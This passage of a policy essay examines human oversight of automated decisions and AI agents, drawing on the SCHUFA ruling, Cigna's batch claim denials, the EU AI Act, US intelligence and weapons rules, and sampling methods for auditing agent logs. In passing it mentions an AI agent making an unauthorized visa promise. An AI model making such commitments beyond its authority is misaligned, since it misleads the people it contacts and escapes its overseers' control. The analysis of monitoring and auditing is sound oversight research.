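In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, when software ranks potential assets, the ranking may itself be the decision if officers approve nearly everyone at the top of the list.

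The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes a similar test into law. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from automated profiling. This defines human review more clearly, but the act also requires it less often, because it allows many more automated decisions than before, as long as people can challenge them and get a human to intervene.

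### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx software compared each procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches, and doctors signed the rejections in batches.

At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 75 doctors over the two months. Cigna replied that the software did simple matching to speed up payment, and that patients had already received their treatment. Those points may support letting software reject some claims by itself, but they are a poor reason to have a doctor sign a decision without examining it.

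Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that California law required someone to examine each insurance claim individually. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge rejected some of their legal claims but let them file a fourth amended complaint. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that one of the three named plaintiffs left the case in August 2026. Twelve days later, the two sides asked for more time in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Witness interviews were still due, and the court had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action. More than three years after the patients sued, the court had still not finally decided whether the law requires individual examination.

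### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. That awareness probably doesn't help much, judging by the flight-simulator students who knew their aid was fallible and followed it anyway.

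Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a firm staffing rule only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not limit how many other systems one person may oversee.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many AI agents won't count as high-risk, and consider the oversight rules a poor fit for systems meant to run largely without people. Baum and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that writing down an agent's limits in advance arguably satisfies Article 14, though no court has tested that argument.

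A European intelligence service could ignore the question anyway, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### American rules for spies and weapons

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, is the basic charter of American intelligence. Agencies may collect information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Inside the United States, or against Americans abroad, they must use the least intrusive technique feasible. The order predates AI agents, but these limits apply to them because what an agency's software does is still the agency's activity.

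The order also requires agency heads to report to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a panel that advises the president, any activities they have "reason to believe" may be unlawful. If nobody has read the exchange about visas, nobody has reason to believe it may be unlawful, so the duty to report it never arises.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons. According to a Department of Defense summary, the 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires people who authorise or operate the weapons to take appropriate care. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts the directive's wording as one of three policy wordings among Australia's military partners, all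 based on the same law.

In June 2026 a defence official went further, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This overstates the policy, because the United States does not prohibit weapons that identify and attack targets without manual human control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The official was right to add that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", but that doesn't settle who in the chain should answer for a strike like the one on Minab.

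The most relevant rules for intelligence agencies were in a framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25. It banned some uses of AI and required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for others. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which would include the framework.

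Trump's memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when they use AI. It also requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action, but doesn't specify how much monitoring they must do. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's promises on rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That is a little harsh, since the memorandum leaves existing law and Executive Order 12333 in place, but those rules contain nothing specific about supervising AI.

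The memorandum also ordered a new governance policy, a classified annex and an update of Directive 3000.09, all within 90 days. In November, Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence that the updated directive had appeared. By then, a Senate committee had approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

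Even a broader version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* would probably not cover a case officer's AI agents. The original 2012 version excluded cyber operations and unarmed platforms. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to any military software agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, but this would still not cover an agent whose message leads to somebody's arrest in another country.

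### Oversight without complainants

The official in the visa case may never learn that the friend who promised visas was a program, whereas Uber's drivers knew they had lost their accounts and Cigna's patients knew the company had refused to pay. Even people who know they worked for the CIA can rarely sue it. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a couple said they had spied for the agency and that it had broken a promise to support them. The Supreme Court held unanimously that courts can't hear such claims, relying on an 1876 case about a Civil War spy. Journalists can't easily investigate either, because the records are classified.

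Oversight falls to people with security clearances. The CIA's inspector general, whom the Senate confirms, can audit and investigate the agency. The CIA's director may block an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The law also requires agencies to keep those committees "fully and currently informed".

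Legislators' oversight depends heavily on knowing what to ask. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the new version of Directive 3000.09 would prevent friendly fire, and gave it until 26 June to reply. An intelligence committee could ask in private for figures that SCSP's reporting template leaves out, such as the share of exchanges that a person reads.

An inspector should ask who set each officer's caseload. Australia's defence department requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for every AI-enabled function, and Blycha and colleagues note that staff must document each transfer of that accountability. If an agency recorded its caseload decisions in the same way, it could show the inspector who decided to leave 360 exchanges a day unread.

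### How much an auditor has to read

An auditor can't read everything either, but can learn a lot about a large log from a random sample. The officer's 50 AI agents together produce 400 exchanges a day, or 10,000 in five working weeks. Suppose 1% of these, or 100, contain a fault. How many must an auditor read to be 95% sure of seeing at least one faulty exchange?

The chance that a randomly chosen exchange is sound is 0.99, so the chance that *n* of them are all sound is about 0.99^*n*. The auditor needs this to be no more than 5%:

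0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* = 299. The auditor won't read the same exchange twice, which lowers the exact answer slightly, to 294. At five minutes each, that is about three days' work. The size of the log hardly matters, since the auditor would need to read 299 exchanges from a log of a million with the same fault rate.

The rarity of the fault matters far more.

| Faulty exchanges among 10,000 | Exchanges to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at five minutes each |
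|---|---|---|
| 100 | 294 | 25 hours |
| 10 | About 2,590 | 216 hours |
| 1 | **9,500** | **792 hours** |

Sampling is a good way to find frequent errors, but it will probably miss a single unauthorised promise. Even if an auditor reads 294 of 10,000 exchanges and finds nothing wrong, as many as 99 of the 10,000 could still be faulty.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who recognises six in ten would need to read about 490 exchanges instead of 294. If a single AI agent is responsible for all 100 faults, 294 exchanges drawn from across the whole log will still probably include a fault, but an auditor who reads the complete logs of two agents, 400 exchanges in all, has only a 4% chance of picking the faulty agent. However, someone who reads scattered exchanges may miss pressure that builds slowly over a whole conversation, so an audit should include some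 complete logs and some scattered exchanges.

The office under audit shouldn't choose the sample or be able to edit the log. The auditor also needs to check that the log covers every AI agent, because no sample can include an exchange that nobody recorded.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that requiring oversight can make flawed software look acceptable while moving the blame to the overseer. He wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show that the software suits the decision and that evidence supports their plan for human oversight. The public would then review this justification before an agency could adopt the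 software.

The nuclear regulator required simulator trials before accepting three operators for twelve reactors. An intelligence agency could run similar trials and, although it couldn't publish them, show them to the inspector general and the intelligence committees. The main objection is that retesting each new model would cause delays. An agency could limit these by testing only the AI agents that contact people, not those that search archives.

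### Writing the law into the software

Blycha and colleagues want the responsible person to make more of the decisions in advance. In their design, an agency registers each AI agent to an identified legal person and turns the agent's instructions into clauses that a computer can check. Separate software checks every proposed action against these clauses and can allow it, block it, forward it or send it to a human. Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who sets the price at which to sell shares and is responsible for the sale even if it happens overnight.

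A clause against offering immigration help might have stopped the visa promise, but only if someone had thought to include it and the software had recognised the offer. Blycha and colleagues admit that a spending limit and a list of approved customers wouldn't stop an AI agent from misleading those customers about prices. For such cases they add a second AI system that judges actions against a standard in ordinary language, though it could miss the same problems as the first.

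The design's most useful idea for one person supervising many AI agents is a limit on how many questions can reach that person. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of groups of agents can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. When there are too many questions, the software restricts what the agents may do or requires a second approver. If an agent creates copies of itself, they share its limit, and it can't approve their requests. An officer who can answer 30 questions a day would then supervise agents that do less, instead of facing a growing queue.

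The design would also record every approval under a person's name. Blycha and colleagues concede that this makes careless approvals traceable but doesn't prevent them. If misused, the record could strengthen the moral crumple zone by providing strong evidence against someone who never had time to read what they approved. Blycha and colleagues plan to test the design in simulations but haven't done so yet.

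### Limiting the number of AI agents per person

A simpler proposal is a legal cap, such as 20 AI agents per officer. An inspector could check it in minutes, and a manager couldn't argue with it. But "one AI agent" is hard to define. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, a person can supervise a single coordinating agent that directs many others, so an officer could stay within a cap of 20 while overseeing hundreds of programs. A single cap would also count a program that searches archives the same as one that writes to a frightened official.

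Capping each officer's total required reading time would avoid both problems. Suppose an agency requires ten minutes of reading a week for each early conversation, an hour once the other person has taken a risk, and five hours near recruitment. An officer with 25 hours a week for reading could handle 50 early conversations, ten risky ones and one close to recruitment, which together take 23 hours and 20 minutes. These times are invented, and an agency would have to find the real ones through the kind of testing Green wants.

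Managers will sometimes want to exceed the cap, for example in a crisis. Whoever approves the exception should sign for it, because that person is deciding how much will go unread.
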